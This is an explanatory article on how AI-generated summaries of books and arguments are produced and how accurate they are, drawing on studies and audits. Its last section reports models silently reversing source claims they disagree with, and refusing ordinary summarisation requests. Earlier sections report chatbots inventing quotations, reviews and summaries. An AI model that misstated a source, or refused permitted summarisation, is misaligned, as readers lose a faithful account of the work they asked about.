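# AI-generated summaries of books and arguments, and how they shape which ideas spread

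## What AI summaries are and where readers meet them

An AI-generated summary is a short text that a large language model (LLM) writes to stand in for a longer one, such as a news story, a scientific paper, a book, or sometimes a whole debate. An LLM is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on LLMs. People who wanted the gist of a book used to go to a review, an encyclopedia entry or a friend. Many now ask one of these systems, or read the AI-generated answer that a search engine shows above its links.

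The change matters most for contested works, meaning books, articles and arguments whose main claims informed people dispute. A summary of a train timetable only has to be accurate, but a summary of a book on immigration or gene editing also determines how much room the author's critics get, how sure the author sounds, and which two or three of the author's arguments readers will remember. Readers who never open the book cannot see those choices.

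### How a language model writes a summary

Readers ask for summaries in plain language. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study in which students used ChatGPT through monitored accounts, reproduces several such requests, including "Can you give me a summary of this article?" Software combines the request with the article's text and splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation. A 200-word summary takes a few hundred rounds of this. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, which is one reason the same request can produce different summaries.

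The model first learns to predict text in general. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that its likely response to a request for a summary is a useful summary. Many current models also write long working notes before they answer, generating them token by token in the same way. This process does not require the model to identify the author's thesis, list the arguments, or check its summary against the original text. The model may do something similar in its notes, and some products add a checking step, but readers usually cannot tell from the summary whether this happened.

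*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) divides automatic summaries into extractive ones, which consist of fragments copied from the original, and abstractive ones, which consist of newly generated text. Early programs were extractive. In 1958 Hans Peter Luhn, a researcher at IBM, described a program that scored each sentence of an article by the frequent, significant words in it and printed the highest-scoring sentences as an abstract. Later programs also considered where a sentence appeared and whether it contained a cue phrase such as "in conclusion". Neural networks then made it practical to write new sentences, which is what an LLM does unless the user asks for quotations.

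This difference matters for a disputed book. An extract can mislead by leaving things out, or by quoting a sentence without the paragraph that qualified it, but each sentence is the author's own and a reader can search for it. A model that rewrites can connect a premise from chapter 2 to a conclusion from chapter 9, explain a technical term, and fit the result to any length. It can also attribute to the author a claim that appears nowhere in the book, in prose as smooth as the rest.

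A summary also depends heavily on the text the model is given. The amount of text a model can take in at once is its context window. The first LLMs had windows of a few thousand tokens, so software had to cut a book into pieces, summarise each piece and merge the results. Fu and colleagues tested models with windows of a million tokens, enough for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has close to half a million words, or about 600,000 tokens. If a book is well known, the model can also summarise it without being given the text, using what it learned about the book in training (model memory). On the screen, this summary may look the same as one made from the text.

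### Where readers meet them

Readers most obviously meet AI summaries in chat assistants, which now have very large audiences. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. Google's Gemini app has grown faster. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, writes that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year before. These are the companies' own counts. They overlap, and they include people who use the apps only for other things, such as finding recipes.

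It is harder to say how much of this traffic is summarising. *How2Everything* (2026), a paper on how-to questions, takes its ChatGPT figures from 2025 research by Chatterji and colleagues and gives "argument or summary generation" as 3.6% of conversations. The share is 5.5% and 7.5% in two public collections of chatbot conversations, though both come from open test sites whose visitors differ from ordinary customers. The category combines writing an argument with condensing one, and the United Nations University page *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes it as covering work on text that the user supplies. It would include a request to summarise a pasted chapter, but a question about what a famous book argues would more naturally fall under "specific info", which accounts for another 18.3%. So 3.6% probably understates how often people get a summary. Even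 that share, applied to 2.5 billion messages a day, would be about 90 million messages daily.

Search engines show readers AI summaries without being asked for them. Google's AI Overviews, the short answers that appear above the links, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, and AI Mode, which turns search into a conversation, had more than one billion, as Pichai (2026) told Google's developers' conference in *I/O 2026*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, in which 60% said they read AI summaries in search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. Among adults under 30, 72% said they read them, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. On a separate Pew question, 45% of respondents said they come across such summaries "often"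 or "extremely often", according to *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*.

Fewer Americans use chatbots than see search summaries. About half of the adults Gottfried and colleagues surveyed use a chatbot, and about four in ten use one to look for information. Readers therefore meet condensed versions of disputed ideas more often in search summaries than in chatbots, and they choose search summaries less deliberately.

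The best figures on what people do with chatbots are about news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use for news had risen from 7% to 10% of respondents in a year, across dozens of countries. Only 1% called AI their main source. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 34% ask for summaries, though summarising was the most common use in Britain and Canada. Young people and people who already follow the news closely are overrepresented among these users, so many of them read the summaries in addition to other material.

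In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the source, compared with 19% for search engines. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so about four in nine of those users say they regularly click through. People tend to overstate such habits, and readers may be less likely to go on to the original when it is a book, which takes far longer to read than a news article.

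The other places readers meet summaries are tools they already have open. Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet can summarise a news page without the reader leaving it. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale audit of this feature. E-book readers have begun to offer similar tools, such as Amazon's Ask this Book, which answers questions about a Kindle title. Word processors and PDF readers have buttons that condense an open document, and Google's NotebookLM turns uploaded files into a spoken conversation between two synthetic hosts. Pichai also announced a morning digest that draws on a user's inbox, calendar and tasks and ranks the items by importance. None of the usage figures above are broken down for books in general or for contested books.

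### Older go-betweens

People have long read about books instead of reading them. Livy wrote a history of Rome in 142 books, of which 35 survive, and historians know most of the others chiefly through brief ancient summaries. Reviewers have told people what to think of new books since the learned journals of the seventeenth century. Clifton Hillegass started the American study guides CliffsNotes in 1958, and generations of students have since used them to write essays on plays they had barely read.

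Abridgements have also brought contested works to readers who would never have seen the full text. A university press published Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, an attack on economic planning, in the United States in 1944, expecting modest sales. In April 1945 *Reader's Digest* printed a condensed version. The Book-of-the-Month Club then distributed it to more than 600,000 readers, so a good part of the American public knew the book only in condensed form.

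Summaries written by people also contain errors, and psychology textbooks provide a well-documented example. In 1920 John Watson and Rosalie Rayner reported an experiment on an infant they called Albert B. They struck a steel bar behind him when he reached for a white rat, until the rat alone made him cry. In 1979 the psychologist Ben Harris published "Whatever Happened to Little Albert?", which compared that report with later accounts. In some textbooks, Albert learned to fear a rabbit instead of the rat. Others added a cat, a teddy bear or his mother's fur coat to the things that frightened him afterwards. Several said that Watson cured the fear, but Albert left the hospital before Watson and Rayner could try. Harris found that Watson's own retellings had introduced some of the errors. The original report was a short article in a major journal, which any textbook author could have looked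 up.

Reviews and study guides are imperfect too, so an LLM does not have to be perfect to match them. A review is signed and public, so the book's author can answer it. Students who use the same study guide share its mistakes, and a teacher who knows the guide can correct them. An LLM, by contrast, writes a new summary for each request, usually for one reader, so an error may pass without anyone else having the chance to object. But a chatbot user can ask what the author's critics replied or where in the book a claim came from, which a student could not ask a study guide. The answer comes in seconds, though it needs checking, as the summary does.

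### Fidelity, balance and calibration

Calling a summary bad requires a standard for what it should have given the reader. Three standards cover most complaints, and an invented book can illustrate them. Its author wants governments to fine citizens who do not vote. The author reports that fines raise turnout and, on evidence from three countries, that higher turnout probably moves public spending toward the poor. In a long chapter, the author considers the objection that people have a right to stay at home, and answers that they may hand in a blank ballot.

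A faithful summary includes only what is in the source and represents its reasoning correctly. This summary of a book is not faithful: "The author argues that fines raise turnout and, on evidence from three countries, probably shift spending toward the poor, and would exempt anyone who claims a right to stay at home." The book contains no exemption. Its author answers the objection that people have a right to stay at home, but the summary presents that answer as a concession.

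A balanced summary gives sides, arguments and objections their proper share. A summary of a book on compulsory voting might read, "The author argues that fining non-voters raises turnout and, on evidence from three countries, probably shifts public spending toward the poor." This is accurate but unbalanced, because it leaves out the book's chapter on individual liberty.

Calibration requires that a summary state each claim with the certainty and scope it warrants. "The author shows that fining non-voters raises turnout and shifts public spending toward the poor, while anyone who claims a right to stay at home can hand in a blank ballot." This version restores the objection and gives the correct reply, but it omits "probably" and the three countries, and it replaces "argues" with "shows". A strict reader could also call this a breach of fidelity, since the author never claimed so much. It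 deserves its own name because it is easy to miss. The topic and direction of the claim are both right, so someone checking for invented facts could accept it.

Balance and calibration can also be judged against either the book or the wider evidence, whereas fidelity is judged only against the book. Suppose other researchers have looked for the effect on spending and found none, and the author ignores them. A summary that matches the book exactly will then be one-sided about compulsory voting, and may express more confidence than the evidence supports. Whether that is a fault depends partly on the request. Someone who asks what the book argues wants the author's case, while someone who asks whether compulsory voting works also needs the other researchers' findings. Chat assistants get both questions, often in the same conversation.

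An idea can change between the book and the reader depending on what material the model works from, which facts it gets wrong, which arguments it drops, how it changes the certainty and tone of the rest, and how it adjusts the summary to the person asking. The idea can change again as readers form opinions from the summary and pass them on to others who may have used the same system.

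## Whether the model summarises the text or its memory of the book

If a reader asks a chat assistant to summarise *The Road to Serfdom* without uploading the book, the summary comes from the model's memory, or from web pages about the book if the assistant runs a search. Hayek's text may play no direct part in it. If the reader uploads the book, the software puts at least some of the text into the model's input.

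Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model rather than storing copies of books. Whatever appears often in the training data, whether in a book itself or in reviews and lecture notes about it, tends to affect those numbers most. The model still retains some exact wording. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that, by its measure, Meta's Llama 3 70B had memorised about 5% of *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker's much-disputed defence of progress, and the older and smaller Llama 2 7B less than 1%. For the academic monograph *Ethnography after Antiquity*, the Llama 3 figure was about 0.5%. Low figures do not rule out a decent summary, because a model can describe a book's argument without being able to recite the text, but they do mean that the model has little of the author's wording to check its summary against.

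Web search gives the model more material, but not necessarily the text of the book. For a recent title still in copyright, a search mostly turns up the publisher's description, reviews and interviews. It can also turn up nothing. Willison recounts in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that in 2024 Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, asked ChatGPT to summarise one of his own articles from a link. The Verge blocks ChatGPT from opening its pages, and ChatGPT made up a summary instead of reporting that it could not read the article.

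### How software handles a long book

Supplying the text is harder when the text is a whole book. An older method, which researchers call hierarchical merging, cuts the book into chunks and merges their summaries. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) cut each document into chunks of 8,000 tokens, around 6,000 words. The model summarises each chunk, then the software joins neighbouring summaries until they reach a length limit, and the model summarises the joined text. This repeats until one summary is left. The literary works in their tests averaged about 133,000 tokens, so the first round would produce about 17 summaries for a work of that length.

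After that first round, the model works from the chunk summaries, without the book's text. A mistake in a chunk summary becomes source text for the next round, which may build on it. For example, a polemic may spend ten pages setting out an opponent's position. If a chunk starts just after the sentence that names the opponent, the model may credit the position to the author, and later rounds cannot correct the error.

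Ou and Lapata tried to remedy this by carrying passages from the original along with the summaries. They tried picking out key sentences, searching each chunk for passages that matched its summary, and having the model cite passages as it wrote. They tested these methods on 151 sets of American court documents and 194 literary works published after 2022, using two Llama 3.1 models. Versions that kept original passages scored higher than merging the summaries alone on almost every measure, and placing key sentences alongside the summaries most often scored highest. Scores were lower for the books than for the court documents.

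The newer method puts the whole book into the input at once. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with retrieval, in which software searches the book and passes on only the passages that seem relevant. The study asked 12 models questions about 103 novels. When a novel fitted into the context window, models given the full text scored about 11 percentage points higher on average than with a single search, and about four points higher than with repeated searches. The questions had definite answers, which are easier to mark than summaries. Most of the models still struggled with very long inputs.

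Later models have improved but still have limits. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 on inputs of up to 365,000 tokens. Several models did well on the easier tasks, but performance collapsed as the tasks got harder. Finding a fact in a long text is a different skill from judging what matters across all of it. *Attention Flows* (2026) reports that models' summaries map onto novels differently from human summaries.

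Readers seldom know which method a product uses. ChatGPT accepts text files of up to two million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, but the model may not read the whole file. In the business version, according to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, only the first 110,000 tokens of a long document (about 80,000 words) go straight into the model's input. The rest goes into a search index, from which the software fetches passages that match the user's request. This works for a specific question, such as what the author thinks of rent control, but "summarise this book" gives the search little to match. OpenAI warns that the approach can struggle with summaries of very large documents, and suggests splitting them up and asking for a "summary of summaries", which amounts to merging by hand. The guide refers to older models, and OpenAI notes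 that the details may change. With these limits, the model would read roughly the first half of a 150,000-word book and only sample the rest, so its summary could miss an author's replies to critics in the closing chapters.

### When memory beat the full text

Fu and colleagues compared summaries written from memory with summaries written from the text. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, and 25 classics, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*, that were almost certainly in the models' training data. For the summaries from memory, they gave each model only the title and author. For the summaries from the text, they supplied the full text without the title and told the model to ignore any prior knowledge of the book. Each model wrote five summaries of every book under each condition.

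The same two models then acted as judges. They compared one summary of each kind at a time and scored the pair 1 if the memory summary was more complete, −1 if the full-text summary was, and 0 for a tie. Five summaries of each kind make 25 pairings, so a book's score could range from −25 to 25.

On average, summaries written from the full text did better than those written from memory, whichever model wrote them and whichever judged them, and many books scored below −20. But for some books, the summaries from memory did better. *Ulysses* scored above zero in most configurations, and *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 for some pairings of writer and judge. *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 with Gemini as the writer, but between −3 and −25 with GPT-4.1. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were unfinished. Fu and colleagues suspect that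 Gemini's usual chapter-by-chapter approach failed because the poem has so many chapters.

For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest of the 25, they suggest that relying on memory helped the models avoid their tendency to neglect parts of a very long input. Another possible reason is that people have been condensing these books for generations, so a model can draw on study guides from its training data. Few recent nonfiction books have such guides.

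The judges scored completeness without the book or a reference summary, so they could have counted an invented subplot as extra information. The researchers did read samples for the four exceptional books and generally agreed with the judges. The prompt is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to contested works, because it asked only for plot and ruled out literary analysis and philosophical discussion. The experiment therefore tested how well models recount events, but not how well they recount an argument.

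A model can still draw on its memory of a book when it is given the text. Even with the title removed, it can recognise *Pride and Prejudice* from a name like Elizabeth Bennet. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 statements in model summaries that the supplied text did not support, and traced 83% to mishandling of that text and only 17% to outside facts, most of which came from one small model. That count would not show whether memory affects which passages a model selects. A model trained on a hundred reviews of a book may pick out the same passages the reviewers did, and every sentence of its summary could still be true to the text.

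### Summaries from memory alone

An earlier experiment tested memory alone. In *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) had six models summarise 50 well-known books, nearly all fiction, without the text or internet access. The models then marked one another's work out of ten against summaries from the study-guide site SparkNotes. Most books averaged between 6 and 7, where 6 meant the summary had most of the major plot points but missed key details or characters. *Pride and Prejudice* scored highest, at 7.46. The larger models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini, averaged 7.9 and 7.5, and the two weakest averaged 5.9.

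Although the prompt included an instruction to ignore adaptations, a version of DeepSeek-R1 produced a plot for *The Man in the High Castle* that Coronado-Blázquez attributes to the television series. The plot also included an amateur scientist called "Franklod Farnsworth" who invents a time machine, and the model grading the summary judged that it mixed several science-fiction stories. A small Llama model made up an ending for *Brave New World* and left out the debate between John and Mustapha Mond over whether the novel's society is worth having. The grading model still gave that summary 5 out of 10.

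This also happens with nonfiction. Little (2023), in *ChatGPT makes stuff up*, describes asking the ChatGPT of the time about *Confronting Evil in History*, a book Little had published after the model's training data ended. The summary seemed reasonable, but when Little asked for quotations, ChatGPT supplied five with page numbers, and none of them was in the book. It placed one on page 97, though the book has only 68 pages. When Little asked for reviews of another of his books, ChatGPT invented three and credited them to real scholars in suitable journals.

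Later models still invented references. In *GenAI summaries of articles*, Bednar (2025) checked ChatGPT's accounts of five academic books on information systems. Bednar did not supply the text of three of them, by Peter Checkland and co-authors, and ChatGPT summarised them with page references that did not match. It credited a 2006 book, *Learning for Action*, with advice on applying AI, citing page 115, where Bednar found no mention of AI. Bednar did supply a fourth book, by Enid Mumford, and had ChatGPT summarise each chapter and then merge the results. The answer cited pages 118 and 140 of an edition with 108 pages. Supplying a book therefore does not guarantee that the references will be real. Bednar was collecting examples of errors, so the paper gives no error rate.

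### Famous books and obscure ones

How much a model can remember about a work depends partly on how much its training data contains about it. Developers rarely disclose that data, so researchers use substitutes. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) takes a paper's citation count as a rough guide to how often facts about it appear in training. By that measure, being well known improves recall less than one might expect. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) reports that correct recall rose from 32.3% for papers with no citations to 41.9% for those with 500 or more, and that 28.1% of answers about the most cited group were still wrong.

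The evidence on books concerns how much of their wording models memorise, and it is mixed on whether popularity makes a difference. *RECAP* (2025) found a slight tendency for models to reproduce more of books that had sold well. *Hubble* (2025) found that small models built for research memorised popular and unpopular books almost equally.

A model's memory of a work may depend more on what others write about it than on the work's own standing. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested which computer scientists models recognise, and found that a high citation count was nearly necessary but not sufficient. Some researchers with modest counts did well because their names were attached to widely used software. Access also matters. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), between 77% and 92% of the genuine references that models gave were to works anyone can read free, compared with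 roughly half of the published literature. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) points out that copyright and paywalls can leave a model with only an article's abstract or a blog post about it.

These findings suggest that a model asked about a famous contested book may largely be summarising its reviewers and critics. This is an inference, since no study seems to have traced a summary of such a book back to its reviews. It is plausible because the book is one text, often behind a paywall, while the arguments about it may run to thousands of pages that are free to read. Many of the people arguing have not read the book either, a complaint made in the forum post *No one reads the original work*.

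In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wrote that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing without endangering freedom, though people often describe the book as a case against the welfare state as such. A model working from the book's reputation could easily leave that passage out. It might also give a fuller account of the objections to Hayek than the book does, which would help a reader who wanted the debate but mislead one who wanted Hayek's own case. In *Do Large Language Models know basic facts about journal articles?*, Thelwall similarly questions whether models that grade research are assessing the article or drawing on what people have posted about it.

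When asked about an obscure book, a model may invent its contents. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and discarded any that appeared in a huge collection of text. Any description a model gives of one of these is therefore invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro described made-up events, places and creative works between 29% and 36% of the time, depending on the question. Across eight models, the rate of declining to answer about made-up things had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare real things, compared with 0.32 for common ones. This suggests that a model may treat a real but little-discussed book much like one that does not exist.

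Training helps explain why models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the goals developers train models towards would produce errors even if the training text contained none. The paper describes a test that asked three popular models for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right.

The wording of a request can make guessing more likely. The six small models that Jung and Gonen tested most fully gave an invented answer 16% of the time when asked whether something existed, and 33% when asked what it meant. A user who asks a model to "summarise this author's argument" likewise assumes that it knows the argument. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chat assistants decline, because a made-up name returns no results. A search for a little-known book usually returns something, perhaps a catalogue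 entry and the publisher's blurb, which is enough to confirm that the book exists, but the model may still have to guess at the argument from the title and the subject.

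## How factual errors in summaries arise and are measured

Most recent studies measure how often models make factual errors in summaries in much the same way. A person or another LLM splits the summary into atomic claims, which are single statements that make sense on their own, then compares each claim with the source and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The faithfulness score is the share of claims that the source supports.

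In the invented book on compulsory voting, the author would exempt nobody from the fines. A summary includes the sentence "Drawing on three countries, the author argues that fines raise turnout and would exempt pensioners." The book supports two of the sentence's three claims, those about the three countries and turnout, and contradicts the one about pensioners.

Suppose the whole summary yields 20 claims and the book supports 16 of them. The book contradicts two others, the claim about pensioners and the claim that blank ballots would also incur the fine. The last two, that the author once advised an election commission and that Australia fines non-voters, appear nowhere in the book. The faithfulness score is 16 out of 20, or 80%. A researcher who excluded the last two claims would get 16 out of 18, or 89%, and one who counted only contradictions as errors would report an error rate of 2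 out of 20, or 10%. Published figures differ partly because of choices like these.

Reported error rates also differ because some studies measure the share of claims that are wrong and others the share of summaries with at least one error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-claim summary has only a 36% chance of being error-free. Under either measure, getting a date wrong usually counts as much as misstating the thesis, and omissions do not count.

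### What readers of new fiction found

Only someone who has read a book can check a summary of it properly, and paying people to read whole books is expensive. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this expense by recruiting 14 people who had already read fiction published in 2023 or 2024. The recent dates also made it unlikely that the models had been trained on the books. Five models summarised 26 books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged each claim and quoted evidence from the book where they could. Checking five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours, and the annotations cost $5,200 in total.

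| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

Developers have since replaced all five models, so the scores are out of date. Just five summaries contained only faithful claims, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. GPT-4 processed about 2,000 tokens at a time and GPT-4 Turbo 100,000, yet they scored the same, so reading more of the book at once did not guarantee accuracy.

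Kim and colleagues then sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by type. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship, and 32% misreported an event. Another 11% got a cause or effect wrong. One summary, for example, said that a man became a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous, when he had become one because he was abusive. A further 11% were general statements about the book, such as calling a largely linear story non-linear. To refute half of the claims, a reader had to reason from several passages.

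A summary of an argument contains mostly causes, reasons and general statements, and few events. Several of the FABLES readers found abstract claims the hardest to document, even when they knew at once whether a claim was true. One gave the example of a claim that a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism", for which no single quotation would be enough evidence. Someone checking a summary of a polemic would have the same problem with the polemic's main thesis.

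### Newer models

Later models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the published figures are hard to combine. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting AI errors, runs a public leaderboard based on more than 7,700 articles in fields including law, medicine, politics and sport. It tells each model to summarize an article using only that text, then judges the summary with its own software. In results from late 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, produced a faulty summary for 3.3% of articles. Several stronger models did worse. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. The instructions forbid inference, so a model may be penalized for drawing a reasonable conclusion from the text. Error rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

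FaithJudge, a different checker, gives different numbers. It is an LLM judge that sees examples of mistakes people have marked. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with GPT-4o at 15.9%.

In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people check, sentence by sentence, summaries of 150 documents, including news stories, government reports and interviews. In English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest for faithfulness at 89%, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 84%. The same models scored five to eight points lower on Chinese versions of the documents.

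The most demanding recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to the models. It compared summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models with summaries written by people. The material included long Chinese fiction, popular science, news, recorded talks and European Union law. Assessors rated the summaries on a five-point scale without knowing who or what had written them. The human summaries scored between 0.17 and 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. The human summaries also did better when the researchers checked claims against outside sources, especially claims that involved reasoning or combined several points.

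Most large benchmarks use texts much shorter than a book. Vectara's articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, or about 24,000 words. So are the documents in the grounding test of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which checks whether a supplied text supports a model's answers. The books in FABLES averaged 121,000 tokens. Current models probably make fewer errors when summarizing a whole book than 2024 models did, but no study seems to have had readers check their summaries of contested nonfiction claim by claim.

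### The European broadcasters' audit

The figures most often quoted about AI errors come from a different kind of test, in which chat assistants answer questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In 18 countries, 22 broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI systems lifted the blocks for the test.

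A group of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They found that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, and 81% had some kind of issue. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

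Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. That gap came almost entirely from sourcing problems. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them. Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently made up two quotes and altered a trade union leader's words in a third.

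Answers to questions that called for interpretation had more problems than answers to simple ones. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of the answers about Orbán and 38% of those about whether climate change was getting better had significant issues, compared with 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. But the highest rates were for questions about Donald Trump's trade war and the Myanmar earthquake, where the facts were changing quickly.

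The audit did not include answers written by people, so it cannot show whether a journalist working quickly would have done better. The assistants have also changed since the test in May and June 2025. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months, though the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the earlier round.

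### Why answering questions goes wrong more often

To answer a news question, an assistant has to find suitable sources, judge whether they are current, and reconcile them, none of which is needed to summarise a supplied article. In the EBU's test, Copilot named Francis as pope while also giving the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, it reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. A test of fidelity to the source would not catch this second error, because a faithful summary of that article would also include the trial.

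The two kinds of audit also measure different things. The EBU's 45% is the share of answers with at least one serious fault in accuracy, sourcing or context. Its 20% figure for accuracy problems is closest to a summary benchmark, but it is also a share of answers and gives little indication of how many individual claims were wrong.

Tests with harder questions produce even higher error rates. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on Halluhard, a set of 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 gave invented or unsupported information in about 30% of cases with web search and around 60% without it.

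Accuracy depends on the product as well as the task. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes how the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested chatbots, search engines and the AI summaries above search results on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries did worse.

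None of this makes supplied text safe. Xia and colleagues, who tested browser summaries of news pages, put accuracy at 82.8%.

### Kinds of error

The BBC and the EBU also published a *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which sorts the faults their journalists found into several dozen types. Four broad kinds matter most for a summary of a disputed book.

The best-known kind of factual error is invention, in which the model adds a fact, quotation or reference that has no basis in the source, such as the Birmingham quotes.

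Wrong attribution means crediting real words or ideas to the wrong person. For example, ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Ukraine's economy minister. A book summary would make the same kind of error if it presented an opponent's argument as the author's.

Merged claims, in which the model joins two statements from the source in a way the source does not, are harder to catch. When Copilot was asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, its answer implied that the controversy had led to Musk's resignation as an adviser to Trump. The controversy and the resignation were both real, but nothing showed that one had caused the other. An assessor who split that answer into "Musk resigned" and "the gesture caused controversy" would mark both as supported and miss the error. Arguments depend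 on such links, so words like "because" and "therefore" have to stay inside the claims when a summary is split. Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to include the causal context wherever it could.

The fourth kind is background that the model adds from its training or from another document. It may be false, as when one FABLES summary described the novel *Wildfire* as the first in its series, when it is the second. But it may also be true and useful, like the claim that Australia fines non-voters.

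Many scoring methods count any information that isn't in the source as an error, even if it is true. Liu and colleagues argue that this is unfair to human writers, who more often add background to help the reader, while models more often make things up. In their study, the instructions for popular science summaries invited explanations of technical terms. The human summaries scored below the models' average when assessors checked them only against the source, but their scores recovered when assessors also used outside knowledge.

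For a contested book, it matters more whether the reader can tell which claims are the author's. "Australia already fines non-voters" is harmless as a separate sentence. "Citing Australia, the author argues that fines work" misrepresents the book if the author never mentions Australia, even if the Australian evidence is good. Similarly, a note at the end that other researchers disagree adds balance without changing the author's case, but the same point inside the summary can look like the author's own doubt.

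### When the model corrects the author

Some errors arise because the model treats a claim in the source as false. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents, averaging 264 words. Both documents in a pair had the same structure and presented their main claim as the finding of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models treat as true and the other conflicted with it. They then asked models to summarize the documents and compared how often the summaries reported each kind of claim as written. A summary that added a separate disclaimer still passed if it reported the claim accurately.

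Every model tested was less faithful to the conflicting version. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 99% to 67%. Larger models generally had wider gaps than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the gap was 7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Llama 3.1 70B. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs and are better at noticing a conflict with them.

Some of these failures, such as refusals, are easy for a reader to see. On documents about health, science and social bias, Claude Sonnet refused to write a summary 47% of the time and reversed the claim only 1% of the time. Tülu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 47% of cases after a late stage of training in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, up from 6% before that stage. Readers of those summaries would believe the source had argued the opposite.

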